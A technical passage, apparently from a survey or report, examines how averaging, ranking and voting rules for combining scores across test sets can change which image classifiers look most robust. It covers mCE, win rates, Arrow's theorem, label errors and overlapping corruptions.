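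Averaging group means assumes that the groups are drawn correctly and deserve equal weight. In *MIEB*, Xiao, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested 50 image encoders on 130 tasks. Their overall English score works out as the mean of eight category scores, although the categories have between five and 45 tasks. One clustering task therefore counts as much as nine retrieval tasks. On this measure, Voyage-multimodal-3 is slightly ahead of a SigLIP model (62.0 against 61.2). If each category score is a plain mean of its tasks, a plain mean over all 125 English tasks would put the SigLIP model ahead (58.7 against 55.6).

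Grouping can also change which of A, B and C scores highest. If sets 1, 2 and 3 form one group and set 4 forms its own, C scores highest with 73.2, against 60 for A and 52 for B. If sets 3 and 4 form one group and sets 1 and 2 each form their own, B scores highest with 60.3, just ahead of A, and C falls to 55.5.

The geometric mean rewards proportional gains, so going from 2% to 4% on one set counts as much as going from 40% to 80% on another. Multiplying every model's score on one set by the same number doesn't change the order of the models, so the geometric mean suits metrics on different scales. It also penalises uneven results, which is why A comes first. It works poorly for very low scores, where a handful of images can double a score and a single zero makes the mean zero. This weakness is why OBoW came first among the 12 self-supervised networks.

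### Errors relative to AlexNet's

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions differ in difficulty. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the same error rate is a better result on fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's. For corruption c, they add up the errors E over the five severities s:

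CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet)

mCE = (1/15) · Σ_c CE_c

Researchers usually multiply the mean corruption error (mCE) by 100, which gives AlexNet a score of 100. Lower scores are better. A ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but it misclassifies about 61% of the images on average, as calculated from the published figures.

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives the corruptions unequal weights. AlexNet's error ranges from 56% on brightness to 92% on impulse noise, according to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). Removing one percentage point of error on brightness therefore lowers a model's mCE 1.6 times as much as removing one point on impulse noise. This weighting implicitly assumes that the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, correctly measure the relative difficulty of the corruptions.

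The choice of baseline can change the ranking. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, and any baseline does make the error rates more comparable. But suppose the baseline model has errors of 90% on the first three sets in the example and 60% on the fourth. C then has the lowest normalised error (43.9, against 50.0 for A and 55.0 for B). If the baseline's errors are instead 60% on the first three sets and 90% on the fourth, A has the lowest normalised error (61.1) and C has the highest (65.1). Both baselines are invented, but their errors are within the range of AlexNet's real errors.

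A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE_c = Σ_s [E_{s,c}(f) − E_clean(f)] / Σ_s [E_{s,c}(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Three networks compare as follows:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
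|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |

DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but scores better on both corruption measures. ResNet-50's relative mCE is worse than AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

The conclusion seems right, but the relative mCE is a rough way to reach it. Subtracting the clean error makes the hidden weights more unequal, so a point on brightness now counts almost four times as much as a point on impulse noise. The measure also compares drops in accuracy, which depend on a model's clean accuracy. Comparing odds avoids this problem. On average, the corruptions multiply AlexNet's odds of a right answer by about 0.21. The same factor would lower ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1%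 on clean images to 39.6% on corrupted ones, close to its actual accuracy of about 39%. One reference model is too few to fit a baseline, but this suggests that ResNet-50 is about as robust as AlexNet, not less robust.

### Ranks and win rates

Mean rank and win rate ignore the size of each lead. They therefore work well for suites such as DataComp, whose tasks use different metrics, because nobody has to decide how a point of macro F1 compares with a point of accuracy. But they assume that all leads matter equally, so B's two-point win over A on set 3 counts as much as its 20-point loss on set 4.

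The win rate is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test set. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, includes a short proof that it always gives the same order as the mean rank. If a tie counts as half a win, then

win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (m − 1),

where m is the number of models. B's mean rank of 1.5 among three models thus becomes a win rate of 75%. A report that gives both numbers has given the same evidence twice.

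The win rate is also harder for a developer to manipulate than the arithmetic mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many of a suite's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On a suite of 24 language tasks with 4,507 models, the median model would need 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean, 12 under either the median score or a majority vote on each pair of models, and 22 under the win rate. On a suite of 57 tasks with 22 models, it would need 16 under the mean and 44.5 under the win rate. The majority vote ignores the size of leads, as the win rate does, so ignoring them isn't enough to make a ranking hard to manipulate. These results are for language models, but the calculation uses only a table of scores, so anyone could repeat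 it for image classifiers.

### The worst test set and mean effective robustness

A developer who can't accept failure in any setting may care only about a model's lowest score. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) call the corresponding principle in economics egalitarian, as opposed to the utilitarian principle of maximising a sum. They question whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another, as it can in any average.

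The minimum is meaningful only if scores on different sets are comparable and a low score reflects the model rather than the test. On DataComp, every model scored close to chance on five tasks, so the worst score would mostly reflect luck on those tasks. The minimum works better when the sets share the same classes and metric, as FMoW's regions do.

None of these rules separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, apart from the relative mCE, which attempts to. Mean effective robustness does so by subtracting the predicted accuracy on each shifted set before averaging:

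mean ρ(f) = (1/n) · Σ_j [acc_j(f) − β_j(acc_ID(f))]

Here acc_ID is the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and β_j is the baseline fitted for shifted set j. Suppose that A, B and C have ID accuracies of 70%, 65% and 75%, and that the illustrative line from the start of the report, logit(acc₂) = logit(acc₁) − 0.6, applies to all four sets:

| Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy | Mean ρ (points) |
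|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 56.2% | 60.0% | +3.8 |
| B | 65% | 50.5% | 58.0% | +7.5 |
| C | 75% | 62.2% | 60.75% | −1.5 |

The order is now the reverse of the order by mean accuracy. B looks the most robust given its ID accuracy but is the least accurate on the shifted sets.

Averaging ρ also assumes that ordinary models follow a line on every test set and that a point of ρ means the same on each. ρ can reach higher values on sets where models lose more accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' results with a single ID test set, for example, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch accounted for about three quarters of the LAION models' average ρ over four shifts.

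### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. It covers ordinal benchmarks, which use only each task's ranking of the models, and the conditions become:

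- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task settles the overall ranking whatever the other tasks show.
- **Pareto efficiency:** a model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so a third model can't change it.
- **Universality:** the rule gives a ranking for every possible combination of task results, with at least three tasks and three models.

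No ordinal benchmark can meet all four. The win rate meets the conditions on dictatorship and Pareto efficiency but fails on independence, as Zhang and Hardt show with nine tasks. The table gives the order of the models, best first, before and after a fourth model joins:

| Number of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

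Before the change, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, for ten wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, also for ten wins. Zhang and Hardt divide each model's wins by the number of tasks times the number of models, so models 1 and 2 both have a win rate of 10/27, and model 3 has 7/27.

Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six. Model 2 therefore has 19 wins out of 36 and model 1 has 16, which breaks their tie in favour of model 2. (The paper prints a win rate of 17/36 for model 1, but this error doesn't affect the result.) The order of models 1, 2 and 3 on each task has not changed, and model 1 still beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks.

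The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose three weak models join the comparison, each scoring 30, 30, 30 and 50 on the four sets. They score below A on every set and below B on the first three, but they beat B on set 4, where B drops from third to sixth place. B's mean rank goes from 1.5 to 2.25, while A's stays at 2.0, so A is now ahead. Anyone who reports mean ranks or win rates can therefore change the winner by choosing which weak models to include, even without meaning to.

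Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves. Adding a model doesn't change any other model's average. But the mean depends on how widely the scores spread on each task, and Zhang and Hardt designed a second test for this weakness.

### Diversity and sensitivity

A suite whose tasks all rank the models in the same order has an obvious overall ranking, but it's no more informative than a single task. Zhang and Hardt measure disagreement between tasks by

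diversity = 1 − 12 · Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / [n² · (m³ − m)],

where R_i is the sum of model i's ranks over the n tasks and R̄ is the average of these sums. Diversity is 0 if all tasks agree and close to 1 if their rankings are random. A, B and C have rank sums of 8, 6 and 10 over four sets, which gives a diversity of 0.75.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that someone could cause through changes that should be irrelevant. For suites that average scores, the change is to replace some of a task's labels with random ones. If a share α_j of the labels on task j stays intact, model i's score becomes

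α_j · s_ij + (1 − α_j) · p_j,

where p_j is the score on the randomly labelled part, the same for every model. The order of the models on that task stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink, so the task has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt search for the values of α that change the final ranking most. They measure the change by the share of model pairs that swap order (Kendall's τ, in their version) or by the largest move of any one model, divided by m − 1 (the maximum rank change).

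In the example, randomising nearly all the labels on set 4 turns the order C, A, B into B, A, C. Every pair has swapped, so the sensitivity is 1.

The study covered seven suites that average scores (VTAB and six suites of language tasks), plus artificial suites for comparison. One artificial suite repeated a single task 100 times, and another consisted of random scores. More diverse suites were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by swapped pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the maximum rank change. The fitted lines include the two artificial extremes. If the correlations include them too, they probably account for some of the correlations' strength.

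Like the other real suites, VTAB (19 tasks, 16 models) falls roughly on the line between the two extremes. Even when at least a tenth of the labels on each task had to stay intact, the maximum rank change for the real suites was between 0.18 and 0.71. For VTAB's 16 models, that means a move of at least three places.

For ImageNet, Zhang and Hardt split the 1,000 classes at random into 20 tasks and compared 112 models. The resulting benchmark had the second-lowest sensitivity, just above that of the repeated task. This is expected, because random groups of ImageNet classes should rank models similarly. An average over ImageNet's shifted variants might not be as stable, since those variants rank models quite differently.

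Whether the label changes are irrelevant is debatable. In the main experiment, a task could lose about 99% of its correct labels, which almost removes it from the suite, and most people would expect the ranking to change if someone dropped several tasks. A more cautious interpretation is that sensitivity measures how much the ranking depends on the weights of the tasks. Even then the result is useful, because researchers include different shifts in a suite so that the test sets will disagree, and an average over such sets depends most on weights that nobody chose deliberately.

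For 11 suites that rank models by win rate, Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive the rankings were to adding weaker models to the top fifth. Sensitivity correlated less strongly with diversity, at 0.61 and 0.50, but on more than half of these suites some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking.

### Consensus rankings and other voting rules

Other researchers accept that no rule is perfect but argue that some are better than the arithmetic mean. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, object that a task with a larger scale can dominate a mean, and that rescaling the scores still wouldn't account for the difficulty of each task. They prefer the Kemeny consensus, the ranking σ that disagrees least with the tasks' own rankings σ₁ to σ_n:

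σ* = the σ that minimises Σ_t d(σ_t, σ)

Here d is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in opposite orders. In the example, the consensus is B, A, C. It matches the rankings from three sets and reverses all three pairs in the ranking from set 4, so d adds up to three across the four sets.

Finding the exact consensus quickly becomes impractical as the number of models grows, so Colombo and colleagues approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks. This orders models the same way as the mean rank, so it also depends on which models are included. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, adding model 4 changes the Borda count from a tie between models 1 and 2 to a win for model 2, while the exact consensus ranks model 1 ahead of model 2 both before and after. By Arrow's theorem, the exact consensus must still fail the independence condition in some other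 case.

Colombo and colleagues tested the rules on artificial scores for 20 systems and 20 tasks with a known true order, reversing the order on some tasks. Depending on how clearly the systems differed, it took two, three or five reversed tasks to push the error of the mean above 0.75, and 10 or 11 to do the same for their best ranking method. The test favours ranks, however, because scores were generally more spread out on the reversed tasks than on the genuine ones. Accuracies all lie between 0% and 100%, so a suite of image classification tasks can't have such extreme differences in scale, although some test sets spread models out much more than others.

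Rofin and colleagues offer eight voting rules and let users choose. The plurality rule counts first places, and the Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The Copeland rule scores each model by the number of models it beats on most tasks minus the number that beat it. The minimax rule picks the model whose heaviest defeat is smallest, and the threshold rule picks the model with the fewest last places. The remaining three are the Borda count, an elimination version of it called the Baldwin rule, and the Condorcet rule, which names a winner only if one model beats every other on most tasks. For the three invented models, seven of the eight rules pick B, and the threshold rule picks A, which never comes last. C wins by arithmetic mean but not under any of the eight rules.

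They also measured how often a new system changed the order of two others on GLUE, a set of language tasks with 30 systems:

| Rule | Average number of changes | Tied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 0 |

Among the voting rules, those that changed the order less often also left more systems tied. The Copeland rule was the best compromise on this suite. All the rules in the table ranked the same system first on GLUE, but on its successor, SuperGLUE, the Copeland, plurality and Dowdall rules ranked a different system first than the mean did.

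Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, question the universality condition instead. Real results don't come in every possible combination, and for some kinds of results a simple majority vote on each pair of models meets all the other conditions. What can go wrong with majority voting is a cycle. In the nine-task example, model 1 beats model 2 on most tasks, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1. The paper describes three patterns that rule out cycles:

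- **Single-peaked:** someone can arrange the models in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it. With three models, this means that one of them never comes last.
- **Group-separable:** any set of models splits into two groups, and each voter puts one group entirely above the other.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

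The proofs for single-peaked and group-separable results also require an odd number of voters. The results for A, B and C are single-peaked, because A is never last. The results in the nine-task example aren't, because each of the three original models comes last on some task.

In the main experiments, the voters are metrics such as accuracy, running time and answer length, and each metric ranks language models separately on 57 subjects. At least one pattern held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. When all the metrics measured accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of combinations, compared with 33% when the metrics included time or length. Most of the model sets were small, and the patterns became rarer as the sets grew.

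The patterns guarantee that majority voting gives a consistent ranking, but it can also do so without them. On OpenML, a public collection of datasets, only four of 80 datasets fitted one of the patterns, but majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one model still beat every other. When no model beats all the others, the paper recommends reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In the nine-task example, that group contains all the models, so there is no winner.

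Gordienko and colleagues didn't test suites of shifted images. Single-peaked results are plausible on such a suite if the classifiers range from those best at photographs to those best at drawings, and the test sets favour different points on that range. Single-peaked results are less likely if the suite mixes drawings, noisy images and images from new hospitals.

### A composite score for image classifiers

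Some researchers combine robustness with other properties in a single number. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet classifiers. Three are robustness to adversarial attacks, to ImageNet-C's corruptions, and to five test sets of images in other styles (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes). The other six are accuracy, calibration error (how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy), balance between classes, focus on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape instead of texture, and number of parameters.

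The team rejected a plain mean because the nine measures have very different scales. They rejected the mean rank because it hides the size of differences and changes when new models appear. Their QUBA score uses standard deviations instead:

QUBA(f) = Σ_i w_i · (s_i − μ_i) / σ_i, divided by Σ_i w_i

Here s_i is the model's result on property i, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation across the collection of models, leaving out the top and bottom tenth. Calibration error and number of parameters count negatively. Since μ_i and σ_i stay fixed, adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others. When the team estimated them from random samples of 100 models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

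Apart from the chosen weights, the formula implicitly gives one standard deviation the same importance on every property. It gives B +0.48, A +0.21 and C −0.69 when the mean and standard deviation for each set are calculated from these three models. C's 98% on set 4 now counts for much less because scores on that set vary widely.

Each of the three robustness measures has a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape have 1/2 each, and the other four measures have 1 each. Together, the robustness measures therefore count for a sixth of the score, the same as the number of parameters, and robustness to the five style sets counts for an eighteenth. The best model by this score is EVA02-B/14, a transformer with 87 million parameters, at +1.08. A large zero-shot CLIP model ranks 243rd of 326, at −0.65, below an ordinary ResNet-50 at 214th. On the style sets, however, CLIP's relative accuracy is 1.04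 and the ResNet-50's is 0.50. CLIP ranks lower mainly because it is poorly calibrated and has 427 million parameters. The ranking is reasonable for someone who needs a small, well-calibrated network, but it would mislead someone who wants to classify drawings.

Hesse and colleagues let users change the weights. When the researchers doubled the weight of one property or group of properties at a time, the list of top five models stayed fairly similar, except when the extra weight was on class balance.

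To measure robustness to new styles, Hesse and colleagues divide a model's accuracy on each of the five sets by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, much as Yamada and Otani's rPC does, and then take the geometric mean. CLIP's ratio can exceed 1 partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes it easier in that respect. Dividing by ImageNet accuracy also doesn't remove its influence. On the illustrative line, an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy has a ratio of 0.86 and one with 90% has a ratio of 0.92, although both have an effective robustness of zero. The QUBA score can therefore count the same gain in ImageNet accuracy twice, once directly and once as robustness.

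## What distorts an average over a suite?

Suppose a new training method changes a network's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on ten tasks by +9, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1 points. The mean gain is +0.8 points, which could appear in an abstract as an improvement over ten tasks. But the median gain is 0, accuracy rises on three tasks and falls on three, and the mean without the first task is −0.11 points.

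The gains have a standard deviation of 2.97 points, so the standard error of their mean is

2.97 / √10 ≈ 0.94.

The mean is therefore less than one standard error above zero. The nine-point gain may still be real, and a developer who works on the first task may want the method, but the other nine results give no reason to expect a gain on an eleventh task. The source of the nine points also matters, because the make-up of a suite can exaggerate or hide a difference regardless of the method's merits.

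### Unequal room for improvement

A plain mean weights every point equally, but some test sets have far more room to improve. In DomainBed's 2020 results, ordinary training scored 98.0% on Rotated MNIST and 41.2% on DomainNet. A perfect score on Rotated MNIST would raise the seven-task mean by 0.3 points, compared with 8.4 points for a perfect score on DomainNet.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists results for SWAD, a training method that looks for flat minima. The table compares its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, in per cent, with that of ordinary training on five datasets. NICO++ has photographs of 60 classes in six settings, such as grass and water.

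| Dataset | Ordinary training | SWAD | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 88.1 | 2.6 | 18% |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 79.1 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 70.6 | 4.1 | 12% |
| NICO++ | 77.5 | 80.2 | 2.7 | 12% |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 46.5 | 5.6 | 9% |

DomainNet accounts for a third of SWAD's mean gain, although SWAD removed a smaller share of the errors there than on three of the other four datasets.

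*The Benchmark Lottery* suggests a geometric mean as a remedy, but for accuracies this makes the problem worse. Going from 98% to 99% multiplies a score by 1.01, while going from 41% to 42% multiplies it by 1.02, so the test set with the most room for improvement counts for even more. A geometric mean of error rates, or an average of logits, reflects the share of errors removed. But on a nearly solved test set of 10,000 images, ten more correct answers can remove a quarter of the errors, so the result depends on very few images.

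### Test sets near chance or saturation

A test set can distinguish between models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a simple model, which they fitted to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks, mostly of language and reasoning:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the inverse of the logit. At a score s, the curve's slope is α_b · s · (1 − s), which is 0.25 · α_b at 50% but about 0.01 · α_b at 99%. The same small improvement in capability therefore moves the score about 25 times less at 99% than at 50%.

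A test set on which every model scores the same doesn't change the order of the models' averages, but it shrinks the gaps between them. If five of ten sets are saturated in this way, the gap between two models' averages is half what it would be over the other five.

Test sets on which models score near chance also add noise. Two models that guess at random on 1,000 images with two classes will typically differ by about two points. Five such sets in a 38-task mean would add a random difference of about 0.13 points, enough to reorder models with nearly equal averages. In DataComp, leaving out the five tasks near chance made no substantial difference, partly because the models' averages were much further apart.

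A benchmark can also saturate before scores reach 100%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared CIFAR-10's test labels with about 50 human votes per image. For 0.8% of the images, the most common vote differed from the label. DINOv3's linear probe scores 99.6% on CIFAR-10, so it must agree with the label on at least half of those images. Further gains would come partly from reproducing questionable labels.

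It makes sense to drop a set from the average, and to report doing so, once the differences between models are within the set's noise. Finding a harder replacement is less simple, because a common way to build one is to keep the images that current models get wrong.

### Small test sets

A plain mean gives small and large test sets the same weight, although accuracy measured on a small set is noisier. If a model classifies a share p of N test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 80% accuracy, that is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.4 for 10,000.

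A comparison on the same images is more precise than these figures suggest, because only the images that exactly one of the two models gets right affect the difference. If b images are right only for the first model and c only for the second, then

difference = (b − c)/N, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/N.

Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 images, and 60 images are classified correctly only by the first model and 40 only by the second. The first model is then two points ahead, with a standard error of one point. If both models were about 80% accurate, treating their results as independent samples would give a standard error of 1.8 points. Calculating the smaller figure requires each model's answer for every image, which published tables of averages don't include.

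Results also vary from one training run to the next, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this variation. Yu and colleagues left Terra Incognita out of their comparison because its results fluctuated so much. In their table, the method MMD has a DomainNet accuracy of 23.4% with an uncertainty of 9.5 points. Because the average covers five datasets, this alone adds 1.9 points of uncertainty to MMD's average, more than the gap between most of the methods.

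### Wrong labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With suggestions from AI models, the annotators drew a box around each object that people notice at first sight. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had found label errors in 6% of the same images and in at least 3.3% of examples on average across ten test sets.

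The exact share depends on who relabels the images. Guo compared the new labels with the 2020 ReaL labels and found that the two sets agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

To estimate errors in ImageNet's variants, Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and a large SigLIP 2, give the same answer. They counted how often that shared answer contradicts the official label, then subtracted the rate at which the two models' shared answers are wrong on relabelled ImageNet images:

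| Test set | Images | Estimated wrong labels, at least | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet, matching classes | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |

The team presents these estimates as lower bounds, assuming that the models behave alike on ImageNet and its variants. That assumption is doubtful for drawings and odd camera angles, where both models may make the same mistake more often. If they do, the estimates are too high.

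These label errors favour some models over others, whereas random errors would lower all good models' scores by similar amounts. Correcting the labels raised accuracy by 0.05 to 1.2 points for the supervised models, two to three for SigLIP models, and five to six for multimodal language models. Part of this comes from more lenient scoring, since any object in the picture now counts as a right answer. A network trained on ImageNet's labels may also have learned which of several objects the label usually names. The effect is large enough to reverse close results. DINOv3 leads a SigLIP 2 model by 86.5% to 85.8% on the original labels but trails it by 87.7% to 88.4% on the new ones. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* had reported that correction left rankings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 unchanged, which may hold for models whose scores are further apart.

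Label errors are most common in test sets made from models' failures, because a model that answers correctly still fails if the label is wrong. Guo expresses this as

θ = π · c / f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the original collection, f is the share of all images that the models fail, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that they fail, and θ is the share of wrong labels in the resulting test set. When Guo kept only the ImageNet images that all 66 supervised classifiers missed, f was 3.8% and θ was 61%, compared with 11.1% for the whole set. A wrongly labelled image was about 12 times as likely to remain as a correctly labelled one.

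Human checking helps limit label errors. Annotators selected clear photographs for ImageNet-A after the filtering, and when one person relabelled a sample, about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard, built from images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, has more label errors. Of its images from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers.

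Label errors can change conclusions about robustness. With corrected labels, the average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models on ImageNet-Hard rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points, but AI judges made some of those corrections. On the half with human corrections, the average stayed negative, rising from −12.5 to −8.4. Rankings changed less. Under the strictest scoring of that half, none of the top ten models moved more than two places. Guo recommends reporting accuracy on corrected labels next to the original figure.

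### Related sets counted several times

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in their model, even though the questions haven't changed. The same is true of a plain mean. If someone splits the first of the ten tasks into two sets, each with a gain of nine points, the mean rises from 0.8 to 1.5.

ImageNet and its six variants are seven of DataComp's 38 tasks, or 18% of the average. ImageNet-V2 ranks models almost exactly as ImageNet does, so including both nearly counts ImageNet twice. VTAB has pairs of tasks that use the same images, such as counting the objects in a computer-drawn scene and judging how far away they are. According to *The Benchmark Lottery*, scores on the distance task are negatively correlated with the overall VTAB score, so the extra weight on these images makes the average noisier.

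For corruptions, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, devised a way to measure how far two test sets repeat each other. They train three identical networks: m₀ on clean images, m₁ with corruption c₁ added to half of its images, and m₂ with corruption c₂. R_i(m) is a network's accuracy under corruption c_i divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is then

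O = max{0, ½ · [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀))]}.

The first fraction compares how much training on c₁ helps against c₂ with how much training on c₂ itself helps. The second swaps c₁ and c₂. An overlap of 1 means the two corruptions are interchangeable, and 0 means training on either doesn't help with the other.

One study found that the three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur and pixelation in ImageNet-C overlapped most with the other corruptions. These eight make up more than half of the score. The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four robust ones, measuring errors relative to AlexNet's (lower is better). They also added a border of uniform brightness around the image and a uniform square over part of it, two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C.

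| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Trained on stylised images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four robust networks improved more on the overlapping corruptions, and three of them did worse than the ordinary network on the two new ones. Overlap also affects which method looks better. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ANT beats AugMix by 63.7 to 65.5 (lower is better). If the eight overlapping corruptions counted as two, with the same average scores, AugMix would win by 65.2 to 66.2.

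Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to researchers' use of ImageNet-C to measure robustness. Noise and blur may also be easier to fix with augmentation.

In a follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlaps. Across 21 networks, the correlation between robustness to two corruptions averaged 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories. The researchers then built thousands of small benchmarks at random. Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.70 with robustness on ObjectNet and 0.64 with robustness on ImageNet-R. Using one corruption from each of the six categories raised these averages modestly, to 0.76 and 0.68. The researchers measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, so differences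 in the networks' ordinary accuracy may account for some of these correlations.

### The choice of tasks

Even a suite without duplicates is a selection from many possible tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* tests how much the selection matters by ranking 32 models on different subsets of VTAB's 19 tasks. Twelve different models rank first on at least one task, and 20 rank first on at least one of the 171 possible pairs of tasks. The top model is different for each of the natural, specialised and structured groups. The ranking on a single task has an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the full ranking (Kendall's τ), and for some tasks the correlation is negative.

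Counting winners somewhat exaggerates the instability, because two models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. The same paper also has evidence that suites are good at ruling out weak models. It compares ten language-model architectures on various selections of SuperGLUE tasks, and three never reach the top five. The choice of tasks matters most among strong models, which are the ones papers usually compare.

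In the ten-task example, the choice of tasks can determine whether the average shows a gain. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten tasks. All 126 choices that include the first task give a mean gain of between 1.2 and 2.2 points. Of the 126 that leave it out, 24 give a gain, 36 give no change and 66 give a loss. A researcher who happened to include the first task would almost certainly report an improvement, even with no intention to mislead.

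Choosing the tasks before seeing the results removes this freedom, but it doesn't make the selection representative. Developers will therefore learn more from an average over tasks like their own than from one over every available task.

### Training data that overlaps the test data

Domain generalisation is meant to test a model on a kind of image it has never seen, but nearly all the networks in DomainBed start from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. If the held-out domain also consists of photographs, the network may already have learned what it needs during pretraining. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing linear probes with fine-tuning, which relies less on the pretrained features.

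With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels, the linear probe did better than fine-tuning on Office-Home (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, it was level with fine-tuning when the held-out domain was photographs (97.7% against 97.4%) but far behind on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The team also measured how much each domain's images differ from ImageNet's, and the linear probe generally did better relative to fine-tuning on the more similar domains. On such domains, a good score may owe more to pretraining than to training on the other domains.

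They recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all. After pretraining without labels, the linear probe no longer beat fine-tuning. They take this as a sign of less leakage, but these networks were still trained on ImageNet's images. Their features may instead be less suited to a linear classifier, since the best ResNet-50 among them scored only 43.4% on Office-Home with a linear probe.

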